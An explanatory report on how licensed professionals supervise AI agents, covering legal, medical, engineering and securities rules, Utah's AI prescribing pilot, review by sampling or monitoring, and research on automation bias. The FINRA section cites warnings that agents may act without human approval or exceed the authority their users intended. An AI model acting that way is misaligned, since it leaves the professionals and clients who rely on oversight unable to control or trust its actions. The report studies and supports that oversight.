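# Supervision of AI agents by licensed professionals: why they may over-trust automated output and what supervisors can do about it

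## What does it mean for a licensed professional to supervise an AI agent?

An occupational licence is permission from the state to do paid work that the law forbids without one. Lawyers, physicians, nurses, engineers, architects and securities brokers need one. A licensing body checks each applicant's training, keeps a register of those it admits, and can discipline them or take the licence away. A *licensee* is a person or firm holding such a licence. A *supervising licensee* is accountable for work done by others, such as trainees, paralegals or nurses, and now by AI agents. An *AI agent* is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as email, files or databases.

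Lawmakers reserve work to licensees mainly because mistakes in it can do serious harm and customers cannot check it themselves. A patient cannot tell from the label whether a dose suits her kidneys, and a tenant cannot tell from a summary of his lease that a clause is missing. Critics reply that licensing raises prices and keeps competitors out, and that there is little evidence it improves quality overall. Those who want software to do reserved work make the same complaint about cost and scarcity. When the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) approved the first AI-driven law firm in England and Wales, it argued that many people and small businesses struggle to get legal services. The start-up Doctronic, which wanted its software to renew prescriptions in Utah, pointed out that all but five of the state's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of the county.

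Utah accepted Doctronic's proposal, and the pilot began in January 2026. The objections that followed illustrate that a licensee provides a client with an assessment as well as a document. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme, arguing that patients who keep refilling without assessment may stay on outdated therapy for months or years. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave the example of a patient who comes in for a renewal and mentions a headache or a rash, which leaves the clinician to work out whether the drug is causing it. The renewal is a short message to a pharmacy, and it reads the same whether or not anyone considered the symptom.

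In the proposal attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), Doctronic wrote that clinicians often renew prescriptions with no clinical interaction, or by asking a standard set of questions. If that is right, patients were already getting less judgement than the licence implies, and software that asks every question every time could do better than a hurried doctor on most days. The remaining dispute is about patients whose problems do not fit the questions, and the licence exists largely for those patients.

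The same applies to lawyers. The State Bar of California says in its *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that competence requires lawyers to keep control of strategy and make the final judgement, as well as remove invented citations.

### Decision aids and AI agents

A *decision aid* is software that gives a recommendation, which a person then acts on or rejects. In a law office, a document-review program might mark a clause in a contract as unusual, and the lawyer then reads the clause and decides what to do about it. In a hospital, imaging software might flag a suspicious patch on a scan for the radiologist. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own AI systems by risk, treats the human's final decision as a defining property of decision support.

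An agent does more of the job itself. To renew a prescription, Doctronic's system checks the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the pill bottle or label, and looks up the latest prescription in Surescripts, a prescription-data service. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. If it judges the renewal appropriate under clinical guidelines, it sends the prescription to the pharmacy, though a physician has to agree first during the pilot's opening phase. It is not allowed to start a patient on a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

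The legal counterpart is Garfield, the system behind the firm that the SRA approved. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, a business owed money uploads the unpaid invoice, and Garfield checks whether the claim is still within the time limit and whether the debtor looks solvent. It drafts the reminder or the formal letter before action, reads the debtor's reply, and can then issue the claim and prepare the papers for trial.

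A decision aid advises a person, who then acts, whereas an agent acts itself and may or may not consult the person supervising it. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the danger with an agent that confidently declares an Alzheimer's patient healthy and so never asks for the help available to it. Doctronic's system also decides when to call a physician, and did so in 28% of cases in the first five months, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Leaving this decision to the software protects patients only in the cases it identifies as difficult.

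The difference between an aid and an agent is a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a five-step scale from a tool under full human control to a fully autonomous system, and notes that most AI agents have not reached the top. The SRA describes Garfield as "not autonomous" because it takes no step until the client approves it. Garfield still works out the next step and drafts the document, so it is an agent, but one that the client tightly controls. A client such as a plumber chasing a debt can confirm that the invoice is real and the dates are right, but he has no training to judge whether the claim is legally sound, so his approval does not replace supervision by a licensee.

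The people who set up an agent largely choose how much freedom it has. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its *action space*. Autonomy is how far the agent works without outside direction, and it depends on how the system is configured. The action space is the set of things the agent can do in the world, and it depends on the agent's tools. A lawyer who never connects the agent to the office email rules out a class of mistakes before any review begins. She can also lower its autonomy by making it pause for approval at frequent checkpoints, which is how *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes low autonomy.

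### An invented law office

In this hypothetical example, a law office uses an AI agent to prepare 1,000 lease summaries a month for clients who rent commercial property. The agent takes about 20 steps per summary. It opens the client's file, collects the lease and any later amendments, picks out the rent, the dates and the tenant's options, drafts the summary, checks it against the lease, saves it, and enters the deadlines in the office diary. Twenty of the summaries (2%) contain a *material error*, one serious enough to change the advice, treatment or action that follows. One lawyer signs off all 1,000 summaries. Her *detection rate* is the share of material errors she catches.

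### Three ways to supervise

The lawyer could approve each summary before anyone uses it. Utah requires Doctronic to start this way, with a physician reviewing every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. The supervisor sees every finished output in time to stop it, but she doesn't see how the agent produced it. A summary that leaves out an amendment looks complete unless she checks it against the lease file. The summary also doesn't show what the agent wrote in the diary. The Utah physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the software suggested, but according to TechTarget, they judged on the information the software had gathered. If it failed to ask about something, they may have had no sign that anything was missing.

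In a *nominal review*, the professional signs off without an examination that could have changed the result. On paper it looks identical to a real review, with the same name, date and signature.

The second option is for the lawyer to check a sample of the summaries thoroughly against the leases. If she picks them at random, she learns roughly how often the agent makes mistakes and in what kind of lease, which a quick look at every summary may never tell her. But any errors in the summaries she doesn't check go out to clients. Philip Young, the litigator who co-founded Garfield, told Legal Futures that he was watching all the documents during the launch and would later move to "risk-based sampling". Choosing the riskier files should turn up more errors in the same number of hours than random sampling would, but it gives a poorer picture of the files that nobody thought risky.

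Sampling usually happens after the fact, but timing and coverage are separate choices. Doctronic's plan has a middle phase between full approval and sampling, in which physicians review every decision for the next 1,000 patients but can correct it only after the prescription has gone out. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals a month. Utah has since used much the same sequence for Nolla Health, whose software writes first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, then reviews the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly after they go out, then reviews at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. A third company, August AI, will also move from review before release to review afterwards in its refill pilot,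 according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

The supervisor can also monitor the agent while it runs, with the power to stop it. She looks at logs of each step, alarms, complaints, and counts of how many cases the agent approved or passed on. Doctronic's plan includes a log of every decision point, automatic alerts for dangerous drug interactions, and a language model that reviews all patient conversations. Pharmacists can send any renewal back to a physician, and the state can end the agreement at any time. Monitoring can reveal things that aren't visible in a finished document, such as an agent in the invented office opening the wrong client's file, or a sudden jump in the number of summaries with no amendments. It is poor at catching a single plausible mistake that sets off no alarm.

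Even a complete log may not explain much of an agent's behavior. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that it can be effectively impossible to determine why an agent chose a tool or changed its plan. The supervisor also needs to be able to stop the agent in time, since a lawyer cannot recall a letter the agent has already sent.

Licensees can combine these methods, but they are not always free to choose among them. California lawyers, for instance, must review and approve every document before it reaches a court, so they cannot rely on sampling for filings. Utah's shift towards sampling depends on a special agreement in which the state's licensing division undertook not to enforce certain rules against Doctronic, or against a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the software authorised. The Utah schedule therefore does not permit other licensees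 to review only one case in ten. The SRA made no such agreement with Garfield, and named solicitors are accountable for all the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong. The Law Society of Ireland's *Safeguards essential in era of AI-driven law* (2025) reported that Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society of England and Wales, also stressed that solicitors remain accountable.

### How a review goes wrong

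One lease from the invented office illustrates the main terms. The original lease lets the tenant renew if he gives notice by 30 June. A later amendment moved the deadline to 31 March. The agent missed the amendment, so its summary gives 30 June. A tenant who relies on that date will lose his premises, so the error is material.

The lawyer reads the summary and writes to the client that he has until 30 June. This is an *error of commission*, because she followed automated advice that was wrong. Now suppose the agent normally flags any lease whose dates have changed. This time there is no flag, so she does not look for an amendment and never learns that one exists. That is an *error of omission*, missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A single bad summary can cause both errors. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes them in the same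 way.

Two different habits can cause them. In one version of the story, the lawyer has read the amendment and notices that the dates disagree, but she goes with the summary because the agent usually gets dates right. This is *automation bias*, the tendency to give automated output more weight than it deserves, even against contrary evidence. Kahn and colleagues cite a real case from the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who ran its branches. Those who relied on the system found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves than that the software was faulty.

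In the other version, the lawyer never sees a conflict because she has stopped opening the leases. The agent's summaries have been right for months, and she has other work waiting. Monitoring a system less because it has usually worked is called *automation complacency*. The two problems overlap, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, traces both to where people put their attention. It also reports that both affect experts as well as novices, so a licence alone doesn't protect against them. Telling them apart is still useful to a supervisor, because an office can require the lawyer to open each lease, but that rule does little if she reads the amendment and believes the summary anyway.

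*Over-reliance* and *under-reliance* describe how a supervisor treated a particular output, regardless of her usual habits. The lawyer over-relied when she accepted the 30 June summary, because she should have rejected it. Suppose instead that the agent had found the amendment and correctly written 31 March, but the lawyer remembered the original lease, distrusted the software, and changed the date back to 30 June. She would have under-relied by rejecting output she should have accepted, and the tenant would still have lost his premises. Under-reliance gets less attention, but it can be as dangerous. Kahn and colleagues discuss a case involving the US Navy's AEGIS combat system in which a bias against automation led to harm.

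We can sort acceptances and rejections into these categories only if we know whether the output was right. The Utah physicians' 91% agreement may include some over-reliance. In the remaining 9% of cases, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. Whether that was good judgement or under-reliance depends on what the results would have shown.

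## Which duties stay with the licensee when software does the work?

Lawyers, physicians, engineers, architects and brokers remain responsible for work they hand to software. Their rules differ on how much of that work they must examine themselves and whether a review at the end is enough. Lawyers have the most detailed rules, and California has explicitly addressed AI agents.

### California's guidance on agents

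In August 2025 the California Supreme Court directed the State Bar, which licenses the state's lawyers, to consider moving its 2023 advice on generative AI into the official comments on its conduct rules, and what lawyers need to know about agents. Mohebbi and Brewer (2026), in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*, told the State Bar's trustees that this had led to a rewritten guidance document, draft amendments to the comments, and a programme of education. The trustees approved the new *Practical Guidance* in May 2026. It explains how existing rules apply to AI and adds no new ones.

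The State Bar of California's main principle on agents is that "the greater the level of system autonomy, the greater the lawyer's obligation" to set up oversight that keeps professional judgement with the lawyer. Before using an agent, she must understand what it can do without prompting, which data it can reach and how it commonly fails. She must reassess it periodically, because vendors change their models, and again when she gives it a new kind of legal task. For example, an office that tested its agent on shop leases in January can't rely on that test in June if the vendor has replaced the model and the leases are now for warehouses.

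The Guidance also lists things that a lawyer must not let an agent do without "meaningful lawyer supervision and review":

- make substantive legal determinations
- communicate legal advice
- prepare and file pleadings, the documents that set out each side's case in court
- act in any other way as the client's representative

A lawyer also must not let an agent send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review. She must not let it autonomously file documents, communicate with a court or make representations on her behalf.

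In the invented law office, the agent reads a lease and its amendments and works out which renewal deadline applies. Deciding that an amendment overrides the original lease looks very much like a legal determination, though the office may call it summarising. The agent then writes the deadline in the office diary. The list doesn't cover internal records, although a tenant can lose his premises because of a wrong date in the diary just as he can because of one in a letter.

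A broader sentence in the Guidance probably covers the diary: lawyers "remain responsible for reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings". Read literally, this requires the lawyer to look at all 1,000 summaries and every diary entry, not just a sample. The State Bar asks her to review, verify and correct outputs with the learning and skill reasonably necessary for the job, but it doesn't explain how closely she must look or whether she has to open each lease.

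### Competence or supervision?

Lawyers disagree about which rule requires them to supervise software. The State Bar's ethics committee says in a footnote that "the duty of competence requires a lawyer to supervise technological agents". Rule 1.1 sets out that duty. On this view, an agent is part of how the lawyer does her own work, and a lawyer who doesn't control it is doing that work badly.

Other commentators start from Rules 5.1 and 5.3, which deal with supervising people. Most states base their rules on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Under Model Rule 5.1, partners and managers must make reasonable efforts to put measures in place that give reasonable assurance that the firm's lawyers follow the rules. A lawyer who directly supervises another lawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the supervised lawyer follows them too. Model Rule 5.3 imposes similar duties for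 nonlawyers whom a lawyer employs, retains or works with, such as paralegals, investigators and outside contractors.

An agent that drafts documents and updates files does much of what a paralegal does. National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026) argues that lawyers must therefore control what an agent is allowed to do as well as check what it writes. According to a New York report summarised by the National Law Review, Rule 5.3 covers non-human entities such as AI. The Bar Association changed the title of its own Rule 5.3 in 2012 from nonlawyer "Assistants" to nonlawyer "Assistance", and supporters of the wider reading often cite that change. California and Florida still use "Assistants" in the titles of their rules.

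Whether a lawyer's responsibility for software falls under Rule 5.3 or the duty of competence affects who has a duty and when she has broken it. Under Rule 5.3, a lawyer is responsible for an assistant's misconduct if she ordered it or knowingly ratified it, or if she was his manager or supervisor and learned of it in time to limit the damage but did nothing. Those conditions are fair to a lawyer whose paralegal secretly disobeys her, because the paralegal made his own choice and his employer can discipline him. They fit software badly, because nobody might be answerable for an agent's mistake if the lawyer could say that she made reasonable efforts and didn't know about it. Under the competence reading, she is answerable because the mistake is part of her own work.

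California's Rule 1.1, however, covers only failures of competence that are intentional, reckless, grossly negligent, or repeated. One careless slip may therefore not be a disciplinary offence, even if the client can sue over it. The lawyer in the invented office is at greater risk, because she could miss several of the agent's 20 material errors every month, and that might count as repeated failure.

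A firm has to satisfy both sets of rules. The State Bar applies Rules 5.1 to 5.3 to the people around the agent. Managers must write policies on AI and provide training, including on tools that run with little or no human direction. A junior lawyer must judge for herself whether a use of AI is proper, and a partner's instruction alone doesn't allow her to use an agent in breach of her duties. The duty of competence also applies to a sole practitioner who has an agent but no staff. Alabama's lawyers got similar advice in Formal Opinion 2026-01. According to the National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026), the opinion creates no new duties, and a lawyer who deploys a tool without basic due diligence on how it works and what it can get wrong has not satisfied Rule 1.1.

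### How other bar associations treat review

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which covers generative AI, gives lawyers more room to check output by sampling than California's Guidance does. It puts a firm's supervision of its staff under Rules 5.1 and 5.3 but treats checking AI output as a question of competence. How much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. In an example very close to the invented law office, a lawyer uses AI to summarise many long contracts. If she has tested the tool on a smaller set and found the summaries accurate when compared with the contracts, she does not necessarily have to read every contract in the full set.

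This makes large jobs practical, but a small test is weak evidence about rare mistakes. Suppose the lawyer in the invented office tests 50 randomly chosen summaries. If 2% of summaries contain a material error, she has about a 36% chance of finding none (0.98^50). Even if she tests 100, the chance is about 13%. She could follow the opinion's example, find no errors, and still release 20 bad summaries a month. The example also covers only summaries, so it is little help in judging an agent that then writes in the diary.

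The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on 31 October, puts software and people in the same guideline, "Supervision of Nonlawyers, Vendors, and Automated Systems". The next guideline covers "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act". The association lists both with its guidelines on managing a firm and supervising lawyers, and it has separate guidelines on competence and on verifying AI-assisted work. This grouping is closer to the Rule 5.3 reading than to California's footnote. The guidelines are advisory; New York's courts make the binding conduct rules.

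Lawyers may need to supervise conversations as well as documents. An earlier New York City Bar opinion told firms to supervise the chatbots that greet possible clients on their websites, because a chatbot might create a lawyer-client relationship (NY Daily Record, 2024). Reading the transcript afterward would be too late to prevent that. A committee of the same association has since called for a national framework on AI within the Model Rules (Keckley, 2026, *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*).

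Florida may go further and put some tasks off limits. Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, reported on 3 December that the state's proposed opinion would say agents should never take depositions (the sworn questioning of witnesses before trial), negotiate claims or do anything that calls for a lawyer's own judgement. By contrast, meaningful supervision can make most of the acts on California's list acceptable. A flat ban is much harder to apply to "judgement" than to depositions, because it is clear whether a lawyer or a machine conducted a deposition, but even summarising a lease calls for some judgement.

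The Florida draft also covers small administrative tasks. An agent with broad access that manages a lawyer's calendar might read her emails, record and transcribe meetings, and notify attendees, and each step carries separate risks. Clients should know when they are talking to an AI program and when an agent is recording their conversations with their lawyer. The draft was not yet final when Robert wrote; the bar's ethics review committee was to vote the following week, and its board of governors would probably hold a final vote in spring 2027.

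Florida has adopted a narrower and firmer rule for court papers. By signing a pleading, a lawyer now represents that she has verified its legal authorities, including any that AI produced, according to the State Bar of Wisconsin's *Florida Adopts AI Pleading Rule*.

### California's statute and the pending amendments

California's legislature has added binding duties to the State Bar's advice. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 574 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *SB 574* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing, traced the bill to a steady stream of cases in which lawyers and judges carelessly relied on wrong AI output.

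The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) reproduces, centres on one prohibition: "An attorney shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence." A lawyer who uses such a system must take "reasonable steps" to verify its output and correct errors in any material she uses. She must keep confidential information out of systems that unauthorised people can access and tell the court when she has used generative AI in a document she submits. A separate provision bars any court filing from containing a citation that a responsible attorney has not "personally verified".

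The two verification duties differ in scope and strictness. According to Arnold & Porter's *California's New AI Law* (2026), the accuracy duty appears to cover AI output in general, while the citation rule covers only court filings but seems to apply to every citation in them, whether a person or software supplied it. The lawyer therefore can't check only a sample of the citations. Mondaq's *California Enacts Rules Governing Lawyers' Use Of Generative AI* (2026) adds that she may still delegate the research, but that on the better reading she can't rely solely on someone else's check.

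For lease summaries that never reach a court, the standard is "reasonable steps". A lawyer could argue that thorough sampling is reasonable for low-risk leases, and the ABA's opinion would support her. The State Bar could reply that its Guidance refers to reviewing all outputs. Although the Guidance only interprets her duties and doesn't bind her as the statute does, the statute preserves her existing duty of competence, so she can't simply ignore the State Bar's view of what competence requires.

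The legislature also did not define "delegate" or "the practice of law". Mondaq's commentary sensibly argues that AI can help with research, drafting and document review while lawyers keep the legal judgement. It also concludes that firms built around automated workflows may continue, as long as lawyers review and decide at the points that matter. But the statute gives no test for identifying those points among the agent's 20 steps.

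The amendments to the conduct rules have moved more slowly. The State Bar's ethics committee approved a revised set on 12 June 2026 for a second round of public comment, which closed on 6 August and is the latest stage listed on the State Bar's notice. The trustees would consider the amendments next, and Mohebbi and Brewer noted that the Supreme Court would ultimately have to adopt any change. The proposals would change only the comments that explain the rules.

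Between the two rounds, the committee softened an important comment on Rule 1.1. The first draft called for independent review and verification, as well as professional judgement, when lawyers used technology. The June version, as described in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls for professional judgement about "all aspects" of the use, including inputs and outputs, but uses "verify" only for legal authorities. Another proposed comment would have managing lawyers make reasonable efforts to establish AI policies, and a third would have lawyers instruct and supervise their nonlawyer assistants in using AI.

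Even the softer version drew objections. Morris (2026), in *Supplemental Public Comment*, supported the proposal overall but asked the committee to replace "all aspects" with a standard based on what is material, and to say explicitly that review may vary with risk. He also wanted a framework for controlling and approving what agents do. Under his test, a lawyer should be able to explain and defend every material decision, factual proposition, recommendation and outside action that AI helped produce. The practical argument for this standard is that a lawyer who must give equal attention to a misplaced comma and a missed deadline will have less time for the deadline. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide which matters are material before anyone has checked them, and in the invented office the summary that omits an amendment looks as routine as the other 999.

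Readers should check law-firm summaries against the official texts. For instance, Mondaq's *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance On AI Use* (2026) attributes to the Guidance a rule that no court paper should contain citations the responsible attorney has not personally read and verified, but those words are not in the Guidance. The State Bar requires lawyers to review AI output, including citations, for accuracy before submission. The duty to verify each citation personally comes from the new statute, which draws on a 2025 court decision.

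### Medicine

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license physicians in the United States, but doesn't license anyone itself. In its 2024 position on AI, it says that a physician who chooses to use AI is responsible for how she responds to its recommendations, and should be ready to explain why she followed them as well as why she departed from them. This is useful because a doctor who has to justify only her disagreements has a reason to agree. The federation leaves the amount of checking to the physician's professional judgement.

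Some states have been more specific. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review all the records it creates, in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. California requires clinics to put a disclaimer on AI-generated messages about a patient's health unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed them. A clinic that wants to avoid the disclaimer therefore has a reason to have a provider read every message, and to have it done quickly.

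California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, governs health plans and insurers that use software to decide whether to cover treatment. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide that treatment is not medically necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. An insurer therefore can't let software issue the denials and have a doctor sample them afterwards.

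The law deliberately lets an insurer use software more freely to approve treatment than to refuse it, which makes sense if the main fear is that patients will go without care they need. It does less to prevent software from approving unnecessary operations. It also sets no minimum time for a review, so a physician could glance at each medical history and confirm hundreds of proposed denials in an afternoon. She would struggle to show that she had considered each patient's circumstances, but the statute doesn't specify what record she must keep.

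Medicine allows supervisors to review only a sample of the work when it comes from another licensed person. Tennessee's rules have long required a physician who supervises a nurse practitioner to review at least 20% of the nurse's charts every 30 days. The nurse practitioner has her own training and licence, and her own board can discipline her. Software has none of these, so the comparison lends little support to sampling its work as Utah's pilot does, although a long record of accurate results could eventually provide part of the assurance that a licence provides for a nurse.

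### Engineering and architecture

Engineers and architects face a stricter requirement than any discussed so far. An engineer seals a drawing to certify that she takes professional responsibility for it. She may seal only work that was in her *responsible charge*, meaning that she had control and knowledge of it before sealing it. The ethics code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) forbids an engineer to sign plans not prepared under her direction and control.

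The NSPE holds that an engineer who reviews documents after others have prepared them, without having taken part in the design, has not been in responsible charge. The National Council of Architectural Registration Boards (NCARB), whose model law many states draw on, takes the same position on what it calls "responsible control." It reasons that a person who only reviews and corrects finished drawings neither controlled their content nor knew it in detail while they were being made.

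This reasoning applies well to software. A beam may look adequate on the drawing even though the design program assumed the wrong load, and an engineer who saw only the drawing would not know which assumption to question. If she had set the loads herself and checked the intermediate results, she would have had several chances to notice the error.

In Case 24-02, the NSPE's Board of Ethical Review considered a hypothetical engineer who used AI to draft a report and AI-assisted software to make drawings. He checked the report thoroughly but gave the drawings only a cursory look, and the client found that they had misaligned dimensions and lacked some safety features. The board did not object to the use of AI in itself, but it criticized him for not overseeing the drawings well enough to be in responsible charge.

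An architect must therefore take part in preparing designs, and sampling finished ones is not enough. It is less clear what counts as taking part when an agent produces 50 versions of a floor plan overnight. An architect who sets the constraints, chooses among the versions and works through the details of the one she seals can reasonably claim responsible control. One who types a single request and corrects the result looks more like the late reviewer NCARB describes. The definitions date from when "others" meant drafters and junior staff, and they don't specify how many decisions an architect must make herself to count as directing a program's work.

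### Securities firms and real-estate brokers

Securities regulation permits sampling most openly. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokerage firms in the United States, and its Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law. The firm must also put a qualified supervisor, called a registered principal, in charge of each kind of business. These supervisors have to review the firm's securities transactions and correspondence, but FINRA's notes to the rule let firms concentrate on the areas with the greatest risk of violations instead of examining every item in detail.

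FINRA allows this freedom but requires evidence of review. The record of a correspondence review must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and any action taken on a significant problem. According to the notes, "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review". A supervisor who only clicks through 300 emails has therefore not met the standard, even if the software logs them all as viewed. Most other supervision rules require adequate review without giving an example of what would be inadequate.

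Rule 3110 covers the supervision of "associated persons", which an AI agent is not, but FINRA reminded firms in 2024 that its rules are technology-neutral and apply to generative AI as they do to other tools. In its annual oversight report for 2026, published in December 2025, FINRA warned that agents may act without human approval or exceed the authority their user intended, and that their many steps can make it difficult to trace what happened. It suggested that firms consider where a human should be in the loop, track what agents do, and limit the actions they can take. These are suggestions for meeting existing duties, and each firm decides which actions need prior approval.

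Real-estate brokers have a similar duty to supervise people. California requires a broker to exercise reasonable supervision over the salespeople who work under his licence, including through procedures for reviewing documents that may materially affect someone's rights. Others can help him with this, but he can't give up overall responsibility. Since January 2026, the state has also required brokers who advertise a property with digitally altered pictures to disclose the alteration. That law doesn't cover an AI agent that answers a buyer's questions or drafts an offer, so the broker has to apply the older duty and judge for himself whether checking a sample of its work is reasonable.

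### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union regulates the AI system as well as the professional. Article 14 of its AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit decisions and courts, and AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices. The company that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. California also calls for more oversight as autonomy increases.

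Article 14 then describes what the system must make possible for the person overseeing it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, she must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

The Act defines automation bias as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a high-risk system. Statutes rarely name a psychological bias, and naming this one means that a developer can't meet the requirement just by adding an approval button. A person who always presses it shows the bias that lawmakers had in mind. But the goal is only awareness of the bias. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to show that the overseer resists it, and it sets no detection rate for her to reach.

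A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A hospital that gave the job to a trainee who was not allowed to overrule the software would not meet this requirement. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. For other systems, it doesn't say how many outputs a person must examine, so sampling may be acceptable for some of them.

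These duties do not yet apply. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them, the National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A private law office's lease-summary agent would probably not count as high-risk, since the Act's entry on legal work covers systems that assist courts and similar bodies. The office's lawyers would still have to follow their professional rules.

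### What "meaningful" review leaves open

| Rules | Who answers | What a person must review | Is sampling enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California lawyers | The lawyer, usually with the firm for citation violations | All outputs, according to the Guidance; every citation in a court filing, by statute | Not for court filings; unsettled for other work |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | The lawyer | Depends on the tool and the task | Sometimes, after a successful test |
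| Physicians (Federation of State Medical Boards) | The physician | The recommendations she acts on | Not specified |
| California health insurers | The insurer, through a licensed decision-maker | Every refusal, delay or change based on medical necessity | No |
| Engineers and architects | The person who seals the work | The work as it develops | No |
| Securities firms | The firm and its designated supervisors | Transactions and correspondence, according to risk | Yes, if the system is reasonably designed |
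| California real-estate brokers | The broker | Documents that may materially affect someone's rights, among others | Not specified |
| EU high-risk systems | The developer for the design, the user organisation for assigning oversight | The system's operation and output | Not specified, except for biometric identification |

None of these regimes allows licensees to transfer their responsibility to software, and several call for closer control where the software has more freedom or can do more harm. They differ on the purpose of human review. In engineering, review is meant to shape the work while there is still time to change it. FINRA wants firms to use it to find the violations that matter most among more transactions than anyone could read.

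Most of the standards depend on a word such as "meaningful", "reasonable" or "effective". Lawmakers have good reasons to write this way. A rule that lawyers must spend ten minutes on each document would require too much time for a two-page letter and far too little for a 90-page lease, and it would soon be out of date. But under a flexible standard, a licensee may learn what was reasonable only after something has gone wrong, when a regulator or court reviews what she did.

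In the invented law office, these words could describe very different reviews. If the lawyer spends one minute on each summary, she needs about 17 hours a month and can truthfully record that she reviewed all 1,000, but the review may still be nominal because she would almost never find an overlooked amendment. If she spends 15 minutes comparing each summary with the lease file, she needs 250 hours, which is more than a normal working month. A rule that she must review "all outputs" doesn't specify which of these it requires. A thorough check of only 100 files would catch real errors but leave the other 900 files unread.

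Senate Bill 1120 is a more concrete model for such a rule because it specifies which evidence the reviewer must consider before she denies treatment. Most of that evidence exists independently of the software's recommendation. An equivalent rule for leases would require the lawyer to open the original lease and every amendment before approving a renewal date. She could still read them badly, but reading the software's summary alone would no longer meet the requirement.

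## Why do competent people stop checking a system that is usually right?

A rule requiring the lawyer in the invented office to open every lease helps only while she follows it. She probably does in the first week. After six months, the agent has been right on 49 of every 50 files, other clients are waiting, and opening each lease has begun to feel like a waste of time. Research on this problem began in aviation, and its best-known explanation can apply even to diligent, well-trained people.

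### How attention moves away

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey explain how competing tasks lead people to check reliable automation less. A supervisor usually has work of her own, which stops when she ignores it, while the automated task continues without her. She therefore shifts some of her attention to her own work. Because the software is usually right, she gets more done and nothing seems to go wrong, so she checks a little less the next time. Her monitoring keeps shrinking until an error comes to light.

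In the invented office, the lawyer might skip the lease file for one routine shop and save 15 minutes. The summary is probably right. If it is wrong, she may not find out until the tenant tries to renew, perhaps years later, so skipping the file seems safe to her either way.

Simple practice does not overcome complacency, even in experts, according to the review. This makes sense if the problem is where people look, since a lawyer's knowledge of leases can't help her with a lease she hasn't opened. Long experience may work against her, because each month without a problem makes checking seem unnecessary. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a study in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

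### The monitoring experiment

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested the effect of competing tasks in a simple flight simulator. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described the main set-up, with 24 adults. Each participant used a joystick to keep a target centred and pumps to keep the fuel tanks at the right level, while software monitored four gauges and corrected any that drifted out of range.

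The gauges drifted 16 times in every ten minutes. If the software missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key. The researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, but also warned them that the software was not completely reliable and asked them to catch whatever it missed. A firm gives its lawyers much the same instructions when it buys an agent to free them for other work.

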